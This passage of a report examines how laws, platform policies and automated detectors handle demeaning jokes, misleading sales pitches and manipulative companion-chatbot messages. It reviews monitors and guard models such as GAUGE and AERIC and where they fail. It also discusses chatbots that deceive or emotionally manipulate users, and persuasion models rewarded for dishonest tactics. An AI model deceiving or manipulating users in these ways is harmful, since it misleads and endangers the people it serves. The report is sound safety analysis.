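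Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot rushes Maya with a false deadline, and she buys a tablet that works but costs a few euros more than the alternative. The chatbot deceived her and changed her decision, but the harm is probably too small for the ban in Article 5 to apply. If the chatbot knew that she drives at six and hid the risk of grogginess, a crash would be foreseeable and the case for applying the ban would be much stronger. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the ban requires both process harm and outcome harm, or a reasonable likelihood of outcome harm.

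A single goodnight message would almost certainly not meet the significant-harm requirement either. A companion app that used guilt every night until a user stopped seeing friends might meet it, because the Act's introductory text recognizes that harm can accumulate over time. A second prohibition, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The introductory text adds that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

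In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choice. An omission can also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was injured.

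The promise that Maya will be sleeping normally by the weekend fits this test well because it is a specific health claim, she would probably rely on it, and the pharmacy has no trial to support it. "The best night's sleep in town" would probably be puffery, which is vague praise that reasonable buyers don't take literally. "Nine in ten people fall asleep within 20 minutes" is true but could still be deceptive if the chatbot doesn't mention the grogginess.

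The companion's message is harder to classify. It might be deceptive if reasonable users took it to mean that the chatbot really gets lonely. Otherwise, the FTC could try to show that the practice is unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Section 5 applies only to commerce, so it generally wouldn't cover a campaign chatbot that made the same kind of unfounded promise to a voter.

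The table applies each rule to the three examples.

| Rule | The "bar" joke | The promise of normal sleep | The goodnight message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, hateful conduct | Probably allowed | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |
| YouTube, hate speech | Allowed unless it promotes hatred | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Probably allowed | Prohibited as misleading | Discouraged |
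| Anthropic, constitution | Left to judgment | Prohibited as misleading | Prohibited if it exploits the user's emotions |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Outside the rule | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely, perhaps over time |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Outside the rule | Probably deceptive | Only if it misleads or causes substantial injury |

None of the six rules clearly prohibits the joke. A developer who wanted fewer jokes like it would have to adopt a stricter standard voluntarily, and could not cite a legal duty when users complained. The sales claim is the easiest of the three to prohibit, but enforcing the rule requires the pharmacy's evidence as well as the chat.

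### Meta hands more decisions to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation companies. It said the rules were not changing and that people would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

The early results Meta published were mainly about scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. In one test, the AI stopped an account takeover by connecting a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless alone. A meme's parts combine in a similar way, but a security system can confirm a takeover with the account's owner, and no comparable check exists for whether a joke demeans someone. Meta also said its systems could adapt to slang, coded words and cultural nuance, but gave no figures for satire or stereotypes.

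Language models have taken over roughly half of the requests that Meta's human moderators used to handle, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes reports in the Financial Times. Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It first used Google's Gemini, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers tended to remove satire they didn't recognize, the models could learn to do the same.

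In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that the company's content moderation was a mess, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that the AI moderation often missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that it shouldn't have. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users with complicated cases found it harder to reach someone who could help.

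Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. These are averages, and Meta did not publish a breakdown by type of content. A system could improve that much by getting better at scams, which are common and often follow a pattern, while getting worse at satire.

The employees' accounts, by contrast, describe failures in detail but don't show how often they happen or whether the old system failed just as often. The tests by Sharshar and colleagues somewhat support Meta's claim for written jokes, but much less so for memes.

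The Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded to Meta's plan within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and asked Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results.

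The Board later invited comments on the use of language models in moderation. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. It describes an Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. The text contains no insult, and someone who didn't know the code could mistake the clip for absurd humor. CyberWell argues that humor and disclaimers can make hateful content look harmless, and that language models need enough context to recognize it.

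The Oversight Board had already faced the same problem in *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*. It overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts and told the company to audit the training data for its automated systems.

### Wrongful removals and neglected abuse

Meta's mistaken removals of satire support the case for free expression. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerned an Instagram post with an invented X thread in which Musk reacted to an offensive post. Meta removed it under its rules on dangerous individuals and organizations, then restored it after the Board raised the case. That year, Facebook also removed a satirical image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz during their election campaign, classing it as a derogatory sexualized image. Washington Examiner's *Meta Oversight Board greenlights ‘satirical’ image of Harris-Walz removed by platform*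 quotes the Board's warning that such errors can "undermine the ability to criticize government officials".

If a platform wrongly removes a post during a campaign, a later apology can't undo the damage, because voters may never see the post. Broader rules against stereotypes would also give moderators more reasons to remove political jokes, and the evidence that jokes make people behave worse is mixed. Board co-chair Paolo Carozza told the Washington Examiner (*Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*) that the Board doesn't want to censor content and looks for a substantial connection to tangible harm before it supports removal.

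Advocates for targeted groups reply that leaving content up can also silence people. Commenting on the two September rulings, Pamela San Martin, another co-chair, said that people increasingly use deepfakes to harass women and drive them out of public debate. The councillor reported the fake video and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it either time. A civil society network says in APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that cuts to safety teams harm vulnerable communities most in countries where online abuse has turned into offline persecution.

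Clear rules don't guarantee enforcement either. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* describes a picture of a Jewish man laughing with a horned demon, above a caption claiming that Jews blackmail politicians and the media. Meta's policy lists almost exactly that stereotype, yet the company left the post up until the Board asked about it. Meta has told the Board that, for hateful conduct and many other types of content, it now relies more on user reports and less on its own searches for violations. This approach suits spam better than demeaning jokes, because people who enjoy such a joke have little reason to report it. That leaves reporting to the joke's targets, who may never see it.

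In November 2026, the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism, reported that Instagram was recommending antisemitic videos, many of them AI-generated, to newly created accounts. The group watched such videos, and within an hour its feed contained little else (Dupré, 2026, *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*). Some of the people posting the videos were selling supplements or courses, so the stereotype also served a commercial goal. Because the group deliberately engaged with antisemitic content, its test shows what Instagram recommends to someone who seems interested, not what a typical user sees.

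Meta called parts of the report inaccurate. It said it had removed no protections specific to antisemitism and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025. The prevalence figure counts only content that breaks Meta's own rules, so it would exclude posts that the January 2025 rewrite of those rules newly allowed. It also combines all targeted groups. The Board had asked Meta to track attacks on each group separately, which could have helped settle the dispute, but Meta declined, citing limited resources.

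## Detectors that read a policy, a conversation or a model's internal state

Meta's exception for satire protects a comedian only if the system checking the post can apply the exception. An ordinary toxicity classifier can't, because it learns from labeled posts and never receives the policy itself. When the rules change, its developers have to collect new labels and retrain it.

Some newer detectors read a written policy alongside the post, some consider the conversation that led to a reply, and some monitor a language model's internal state while it writes. This extra information could help detect harmful jokes or sales pitches that contain no hostile words, but the published tests mostly cover other kinds of content.

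### The "bar" joke under a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that check content against a policy the developer supplies. The content can be one message or a whole chat. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. To change the rules, the developer only has to edit the policy. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

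Suppose a humor site writes a policy that labels a joke demeaning if the answers to the first three questions below are yes and the answer to the fourth is no.

| Question | Answer for the "bar" joke | A joke with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target: does it refer to a social group? | Yes, the Irish | One about a man who can't park |
| Stereotype: does it depend on a generalization about that group? | Yes, that Irish people drink too much | The same joke about a Norwegian |
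| Framing: does it present the group as ridiculous or inferior? | Yes, it treats drunkenness as a fact about the Irish | One in which a sober Irishman outwits a landlord who assumes he is drunk |
| Purpose: does it use the stereotype in order to criticize it? | No, it only aims to amuse | One in which a satirist plays a bigot |

The joke would count as demeaning under the policy even though it contains no slur, because none of the questions is about hostile wording. The third answer is debatable. Someone who agrees with Christie Davies that ethnic jokes are conventions might say this one ridicules nobody. The caption also doesn't show whether an Irish comedian wrote it affectionately.

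Answering the stereotype question requires knowledge about the group. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) tests a system of several AI agents that adds context about the targeted community. The system caught 75% of implicit hate, compared with 42% to 59% for ordinary prompts, and the published scores imply that it flagged about 3% of harmless texts. Some of the hate it missed relied on stereotypes that take wider social and political knowledge to recognize.

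### Rules with exceptions

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models had to apply several policies to each text at once, and a text counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model labeled 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many policies each text involved, so it is hard to judge how poor a score below 50% is.

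The two models had F1 scores of 79.3 and 79.9 on the ToxicChat benchmark, slightly below the 82.8 that the Qwen Team reported for its largest guard model in loose mode. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can do better. It also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they are supposed to apply. Moderators therefore have to check even convincing explanations against the policy.

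*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, averaging about 13 turns. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions that can excuse a violation and conditions that can make a rule stricter. The third expressed similar rules using fictional concepts that no model could have learned in training. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

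| Type of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Fictional concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

Exact match is a strict measure, since a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake counted as failure. But gpt-oss-safeguard-120b also did much worse on a less strict measure. Of all the rules that either the model or the answer key marked as broken, the two disagreed on 18% when the rules were independent and 52% when the policy had exceptions and conditions.

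Asking the model about one rule at a time restored most of the lost accuracy, partly because the researchers had already sorted out which exceptions and conditions applied to which rule. To get the same benefit, a site has to do that sorting itself and then run the model once per rule.

The models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled it, and missed other details that ruled it out. They also sometimes assumed that speakers endorsed claims they had quoted or denied. With a satire exception, a model might make either error, excusing a hateful post because its caption includes the word "parody" or flagging a satirist for a line spoken by the bigot in the sketch.

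Language models wrote the conversations, the policies and the labels used as the answer key. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels in the samples they reviewed. GPT-5.5 refused to assess 7.9% of the conversations when it had the whole policy, and its scores exclude those conversations.

### Splitting a definition into questions

The humor site's policy combines the answers to separate questions into a verdict. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested that approach on four hate speech datasets, mainly using decision models, which choose from a list of answers without writing out their reasoning. In one version, the model judged directly whether a text was hateful. In the other, it usually judged whether the text targeted people for their identity and whether it was abusive, and the text was labeled hateful only if both answers were yes.

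Splitting the question significantly improved accuracy in 6 of 30 comparisons on three of the datasets and reduced it in 11. On the fourth dataset, it never helped significantly, and one small model caught 17% of the hateful texts instead of 76%. When a text is flagged only if every answer is yes, a single wrong "no" lets it through. If a model correctly answered each of the humor site's first three questions 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would answer yes to all three for about 73% of demeaning jokes.

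The split version does let a moderator see which answer decided the case. If a comedian appeals, the moderator can disagree with the answer on framing without reviewing the other answers again.

The questions also differed in difficulty. All six decision models scored above 92 out of 100 at identifying the group a text mentioned, but none scored above 54 at naming the type of abuse, such as a threat or a dehumanizing comparison. The scores for type were lower partly because some types were rare in the data, but the gap suggests the humor site's question about framing would be harder than its question about the target.

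Giving the models a dataset's definition of hate speech, rather than only asking whether a text was hateful, changed up to 28% of their verdicts. It significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 8 of 28 comparisons, reduced it in 8 and made no clear difference in the rest. Paschalides and colleagues point out that a model can follow a definition correctly and still disagree with the label. Some of the apparent losses may therefore have occurred because the annotators departed from the definition.

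That study also retested CoPE, an earlier policy-reading model. Supplying the definition reduced CoPE's agreement with the labels on three of the four datasets, even though its developers had trained it to follow definitions. *CoPE* (2025) reports an F1 score of 91 for the model on the developers' own hate speech test, compared with 87 for GPT-4o. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy for a newer guard with 4 billion parameters, but also on its developers' own test set.

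### Cost, delay and a real platform

Models that write out their reasoning take more time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with a fast mode that returns only the verdict and a slower mode that explains it. *LPG* (2026) shortens the reasoning by having the model assess only the rules that seem relevant.

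Paschalides and colleagues measured the trade-off for models that returned a verdict without an explanation. Jev is a hosted decision model from TypeSafe, and the other two are general models from OpenAI. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. The times and costs are for the constructed sentences.

| Model | Score on constructed sentences | Score on real comments | Median time per text | Cost per 1,000 texts |
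|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0 | 69.1 | 0.34 seconds | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.4 | 69.1 | 0.84 seconds | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.6 | 68.2 | 1.43 seconds | $1.18 |

GPT-6 Sol cost about 36 times as much as Jev and was no better on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Asking Jev two or three questions instead of one raised its cost by 64% to 139% but added little delay.

A full platform policy costs more to process. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general models about 3,000 words of policy for the social network Bluesky. Their figures imply that processing 1,000 posts, many with images, cost about $12 with Gemini 3.5 and $16 with GPT-5.6. Meta's policies are almost nine times as long as the Bluesky text.

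On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the posts human annotators considered harmful, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own moderation system caught 12%, with no false alarms. Fewer than 30 of the posts were harmful, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap is large. The models flagged roughly half as many posts when given detailed rules as when given short descriptions of the banned categories.

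Meta's Llama Guard had an F1 score of 14, compared with 44 for the general model it was based on, and it still did worse when given the full policy. Its specialized training may have made it too specific to its original categories.

When Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each left about half the rules uncited, though many of those may not have been relevant. When one model labeled a post "rude" and the other considered it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. Two models given the same policy can therefore disagree about a joke because they weigh the policy's exceptions differently.

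### GAUGE and the direction of a conversation

A policy-reading model that receives Maya's whole chat could connect the sleep tablet's side effects with her drive at six. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, which was designed with children in mind and is meant to detect a different problem, where a chatbot makes someone's distress worse by repeatedly agreeing with it, even if each reply is gentle. One case that prompted the work was a lawsuit over a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The chatbot had responded with affection to a message that hinted at suicide.

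GAUGE uses a language model's next-token probabilities to measure how likely the model was to write each word on a fixed list of emotional words. If a chatbot writes "Nobody understands you the way I do", words like "hopeless" and "abandoned" may have become more probable even though the chatbot didn't write them. A filter that reads only the finished sentence can't detect that change.

For a reply of T tokens, let rₖ be the list of log-probabilities for the emotional words at token k. GAUGE averages these lists:

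z = (1/T) Σₖ rₖ

It then compares z with a set of weights, λ, that it has learned from labeled dialogues. During training, each dialogue adjusts the weights:

λ ← (1 − β)λ + αSẑ

Here, ẑ is z scaled to length 1, α controls how much each dialogue changes the weights, and β controls how quickly the influence of earlier dialogues fades. S is +1 for a harmful dialogue and −1 for a safe one, so the weights move toward the patterns of harmful dialogues and away from those of safe ones. GAUGE's main risk score for a new reply is the cosine of the angle between λ and z, which is high when the reply's pattern resembles those of harmful dialogues.

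GAUGE scores a single reply rather than a whole conversation, and earlier messages affect the score only by influencing the model's probabilities. A companion app could use GAUGE to check a goodnight message, but the score wouldn't show that the app had made the user feel guilty every night for a month.

The researchers tested GAUGE on parts of DiaSafety, a public collection of about 10,000 dialogues in which the danger usually depends on context. A reply might ignore a risk that the user has mentioned or agree with a toxic remark. They used the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The middle column of the table shows each detector's AUROC, which is how often it would score a randomly chosen harmful dialogue above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50%.

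| Detector | Harmful dialogue scored higher | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 51% | 62.8 |
| ToxicBERT | 34% | 26.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59% | 36.3 |
| GAUGE | 67% | 64.2 |

HateBERT and ToxicBERT are classifiers for abusive language. HateBERT did no better than guessing, and ToxicBERT usually ranked the two dialogues in the wrong order. GAUGE ranked them best, but it had learned its weights from DiaSafety's training examples, an advantage that general-purpose filters lack.

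HateBERT's results suggest that about 46% of the test dialogues were harmful. If so, a filter that flagged every dialogue would have an F1 score of about 63, almost the same as GAUGE's. GAUGE's ranking is informative, but these results don't show that it could flag harmful replies without also flagging many safe ones.

Park and colleagues also tested 299 requests that were unsuitable for children but mostly free of toxic wording. Llama Guard 3 missed 97% of them, and GAUGE missed 6%. Because the published result gives no false alarm rate, a detector that blocked every request would have scored better than both.

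GAUGE adds only 2% to 3% to computing time because it reuses probabilities that the model has already calculated. However, it can give a high risk score to sympathetic statements, such as "I understand why you feel hopeless," that a good counselor might make. Its fixed word list also covers slang and emojis poorly, which is a serious weakness in a tool for teenagers.

### Reading a model's hidden states

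As a language model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it derives the probabilities for the next one. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads these hidden states for signs that a reply is about to become harmful. It calculates three scores at each token. The first, f, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The second, c, measures signs that the reply is safe and supportive. The third, r, measures how far the reply is moving toward the kind of unsafe answer seen in training, given the user's request. AERIC combines them:

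g = f − αc + βr

The constants α and β set the weight of the second and third scores. To avoid reacting to a single odd token, AERIC then calculates a running score m:

mₜ = 0.3gₜ + 0.7mₜ₋₁

If g jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, m would be 0.3 after one token, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. AERIC raises an alert when m reaches a threshold.

AERIC scored the harmful DiaSafety reply above the safe one 71% of the time using hidden states from Qwen3-8B and 72% using those from Gemma-4-E4B, both open models. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that checks text as it appears, did so 68% of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so AERIC's advantage is modest. Its results aren't directly comparable with GAUGE's 67% because Park and colleagues used only parts of DiaSafety.

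On a set of good and bad personal advice, AERIC ranked the examples correctly 86% of the time with Qwen and 83% with Gemma, compared with 82% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Most of its success came from the score for supportive replies. With Qwen, the first score alone was right 69% of the time, and adding the second raised that to 84%. GAUGE has no score for supportive replies, which may be one reason it handles sympathy poorly.

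AERIC slowed Qwen by 2.3%, compared with 79% for running Qwen3Guard-Stream alongside it. But AERIC needs access to the model's hidden states, which normally only the company running the model has. GAUGE has a milder version of this problem because it needs token probabilities. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of LLM judges, notes that many leading commercial models no longer provide these to outside developers.

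A platform that receives a finished joke gets neither. It could run the joke through an open model and read that model's hidden states. AERIC's DiaSafety test presumably worked this way, since the replies already existed. The platform would have to pay to run the open model, so the monitor would no longer be almost free.

AERIC was trained mainly on explicitly harmful replies but still ranked implicitly harmful ones better than chance. The method worked with two model families, Qwen and Gemma, but each needed its own monitor. The study did not show whether a monitor fitted to Qwen would work on Gemma, or whether the method works for larger models or in other languages.

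AERIC also raised alerts early when users made openly harmful requests. With Qwen, it flagged 64% of the replies to one set of these requests within 64 tokens, and 57.5% within the first eight. A reply has barely begun after eight tokens, so the monitor may have been reacting mostly to the request. Reacting to the request would help little with the "bar" joke, because the user only asked for something funny.

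### How consistent LLM judges are

A general model that applies a policy is also an LLM judge, and LLM judges supplied many of the stereotype, honesty and manipulation ratings in research on jokes and persuasion. *Jagged Judges* tested how stable nine leading models' verdicts were on 14 tasks, including judging toxicity and safety. When the researchers repeated a question or changed the prompt without adding information, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on average. The researchers had chosen items likely to make judges uncertain, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary posts, though jokes may well be closer to the uncertain items.

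A stable judge can also be consistently wrong. Repeating the question would not have revealed that the judge in the study by Dogra and colleagues gave its top rating too often. Agreement among several models was the best inexpensive sign of which verdicts were stable, but models can make the same mistake.

Larger changes to the prompt had mixed effects. In the Bluesky study, 95% to 96% of the models' verdicts stayed the same as the researchers added more of the policy. Supplying a definition had a much larger effect on some of the small models that Paschalides and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models and content, and many of the Bluesky posts were plainly harmless or contained sexual material, which is easier to recognize than a demeaning joke.

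Judges may also share preferences with the models they grade. If both were trained on the same jokes, the judge might score a stereotype highly for the same reason the generator produced it, as automated humor raters may already do. None of these stability tests measures how much such preferences affect moderation. Measuring that would require comparing each judge's errors on text from its own model family, from other models and from people.

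Changing the group named in a sentence can also change the verdict. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a sentence's hate score is 0.88 when it names Black people, 0.69 for White people and 0.82 for immigrants. To address this, they query the model again when a combined risk score reaches 0.35. Half of that score comes from the variance in the sentence's results across groups, divided by 0.25, the largest variance possible. The other half averages how inconsistently the model treats each group across many sentences.

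The variance in their example is about 0.006, which adds about 0.01 to the risk score. For the score to reach 0.35, its other half would need extreme swings across the rest of the data. Under the published formula, the second check would therefore almost certainly not run on the example that illustrates it. A lower threshold would fix that but trigger more second checks.

### Jokes and pitches with a legitimate purpose

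No published test seems to measure how well gpt-oss-safeguard, GAUGE or AERIC handles jokes or sales pitches written for a legitimate purpose. Sharshar and colleagues tested general models on jokes, but did not check whether a model could apply a platform's own policy that includes an exception for satire.

The constructed sentences on which GPT-6 Sol scored 97.6 include harmless uses of alarming language, such as reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate. They are short and clear, unlike much satire. In the Bluesky study, no model with the full policy flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified news organizations, universities, governments and nonprofits, which is some reassurance about honest advocacy. However, none of Bluesky's nine main labels covers manipulation, so a misleading appeal for donations might have passed as easily as an honest one.

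GAUGE and AERIC might even rate a misleading pitch favorably. The pharmacy chatbot's "You deserve a proper rest" is warm and contains no negative emotion for GAUGE to detect. AERIC lowers its risk score when a reply seems supportive, as a friendly sales message could. Only the policy-reading model could read the pharmacy's list of side effects along with the chat. Researchers could test this model with matched pairs of pitches, one that mentions the grogginess and one that leaves it out, and see whether it flags only the second.

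## How to combine the checks

The order of the checks can matter as much as their quality. A model that receives the pharmacy's list of side effects might detect what the chatbot left out, but only if the system sends it Maya's chat. If a toxicity filter runs first and passes on only the chats it flags, the model never receives a warm and polite sales pitch.

Layered moderation checks content at several points, from when a model generates it to audits months later. Each layer has information the others lack.

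| Layer | Information it adds | Example of what it could catch or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the generator | The goal, and the other versions the model could have written | A stereotyped caption that barely beats a harmless one |
| Surface filter | The wording of every item, at almost no cost | A slur |
| Task-specific check | The policy and the facts for this kind of content | A pitch that leaves out the grogginess |
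| Conversation or account monitoring | Earlier messages and repeated behavior | A companion app that uses guilt every night |
| Human review and appeal | The writer's explanation and knowledge of the community | An affectionate joke that a model mistook for an insult |
| Later audits | Complaints, refunds and a sample of what the other layers passed | A kind of harm that no check was looking for |

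A humor site that runs its own model controls all six layers. A social network that hosts other people's posts usually lacks the first, because it never receives the versions the writer rejected.

### A penalty or a limit

The later layers can only act on what the generator produces, so the first decision is what to reward. Single-objective selection ranks outputs only by a score H, such as funniness. Dogra and colleagues call for joke generation that weighs humor against safety, but they did not test it. One way to do it is to keep the output with the highest H − λS, where S is a harm score and λ is its weight. Another is to set a limit on S and keep the funniest output within it.

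Suppose a pub uses a model to write five jokes for its social media page, and assume for now that S measures harm perfectly. Both scores run from 0 to 10.

| Joke about | H | S | H − 0.1S | H − 0.2S | H − 0.5S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority, with a slur | 9.6 | 9 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| A drunk Irishman | 9.2 | 6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| A forgetful old professor | 8.2 | 3 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
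| The pub's "bloody prices" | 8.0 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| The rain | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The joke with the slur wins with no penalty or with λ at 0.1. The joke about the drunk Irishman wins at 0.2, and the one about prices wins at 0.5. A limit of 3 selects the joke about the professor, and a limit of 1 selects the one about prices.

No value of λ would select the joke about the professor, because it scores higher than the joke about prices only if λ is below 0.1, and higher than the joke about the drunk Irishman only if λ is above 0.33. A developer who wants the funniest joke with no more than mild stereotyping therefore needs to set a limit on stereotyping instead of adjusting λ.

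A penalty also lets funniness offset harm. When λ is 0.2, an extra 1.2 points of funniness offset six more points of harm. A limit prevents that trade, but it treats a score of 3.1 quite differently from a score of 3.0, and it leaves the pub with nothing to post if all five jokes exceed it. A penalty always selects a joke, even if all five are demeaning. A developer can use both, but a limit seems better suited to harm that no sale or laugh could justify, such as an invented medical claim, and a penalty to matters of degree.

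Now suppose S is a toxicity score based mainly on wording. The slur still gets a 9 and the joke about prices gets a 1 for "bloody", but the other three get 0. The joke about the drunk Irishman ranks first under any limit below 9 and with any λ above about 0.04. A stricter limit or a heavier penalty only counts against the joke about prices, so the result doesn't change.

The pub example needs a separate score and weight for stereotyping, because stereotypicality and toxicity are only weakly correlated. A sales pitch needs a deception score based on the product's records. Averaging the scores would undo the benefit of separating them, because a caption that scores 8 for stereotyping and 0 for toxicity would average 4 and pass a threshold of 5.

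### Training with a penalty

Wei and colleagues tested H − λS on the models they trained as prosecutors in Old Bailey trials. A judge model checked each argument for 11 unacceptable strategies, and they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. Using a strategy therefore increased the reward only if it raised the juror's stated probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points.

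After 200 training steps with the penalty, the average number of unacceptable strategies had fallen by 56.7% in the 4B model and 55.3% in the 8B model. The models still became about 27% and 26% more persuasive. Without the penalty, they had gained about 76% and 132% in half as many steps, so avoiding those strategies greatly limited how persuasive they became.

Training models first on 614 transcripts in which GPT-5.4-mini used no unacceptable strategy partly avoided that drawback. With the same penalty, these models cut unacceptable strategies by 72.1% and 60.5%, and gained 31.0% and 48.5% in persuasion. A penalty only discourages dishonest arguments, and the transcripts apparently helped the models learn honest ones.

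Coercion, such as pressing the juror to update their belief, fell more than distortion, such as inventing evidence, possibly because pressure is visible in the wording, while a judge has to check a distorted claim against the case file. The same judge model supplied the penalties and counted the strategies afterward, so some of the measured improvement may come from tactics it misses, like the joke that wins when S measures only toxicity. To rule that out, a different judge model or people would have to recount the strategies.

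### Training with a limit

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, using separate human judgments for each. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, it then trains a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a limit:

Maximize E[H] subject to E[S] ≤ τ

Here, E is the average over the chatbot's responses and τ is the limit. A limit on the average is looser than a limit on each response. If the pub posted nine jokes with a harm score of 0 and one with a score of 9, the average would be 0.9, which meets a limit of 1.

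The 2025 paper adds a guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, that the trained model stays within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model writes, without retraining it, so a company could change its limit more cheaply. Both methods still depend on the harm score, so if the score misses the drunk Irishman, the guarantee doesn't cover that example.

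OpenAI uses another rule, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). A response earns a high reward only if it is both helpful and safe, and an unsafe response earns nothing, however helpful it is. The model can also earn a reward for offering a safe alternative. If the pub asked for a joke with a slur, the model could write a different joke, which would be more useful than a refusal.

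It is hard to know in advance which λ will produce an acceptable amount of harm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) lets the developer specify a maximum rate instead, such as stereotypes in at most 2% of captions. During training, λ rises while the model exceeds that rate and falls while the model is below it.

They also found a flaw in the usual way of combining scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides their scores by the spread among them. If a developer adds up funniness and harm before this step, the score that varies more gets more influence. For example, if funniness varies twice as much as harm, equal weights give harm only half the influence of funniness. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardizing each score before combining them. Wei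 and colleagues combined theirs first, so the effective strength of their penalty may have changed during training.

Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a simple grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. The results support the mechanism, but they don't show that anyone can set a rate of stereotyping for a joke generator and get that rate.

### What the deeper check receives

Some harm will remain however the developer trains the model. Suppose the model produces 10,000 captions, pitches and speeches, of which 300 are implicitly harmful. A surface filter that uses little compute catches 20% of those 300 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs. A deeper check, perhaps by a model that reads the policy, catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. The table shows the results of combining the two checks in different ways, assuming their errors are independent.

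| Arrangement | Harmful outputs caught (of 300) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 9,700) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 60 | 97 | 38% |
| Deeper check reads only what the filter flags | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| Deeper check alone reads everything | 180 | 485 | 27% |
| Both read everything, and either can flag | 204 | 577 | 26% |

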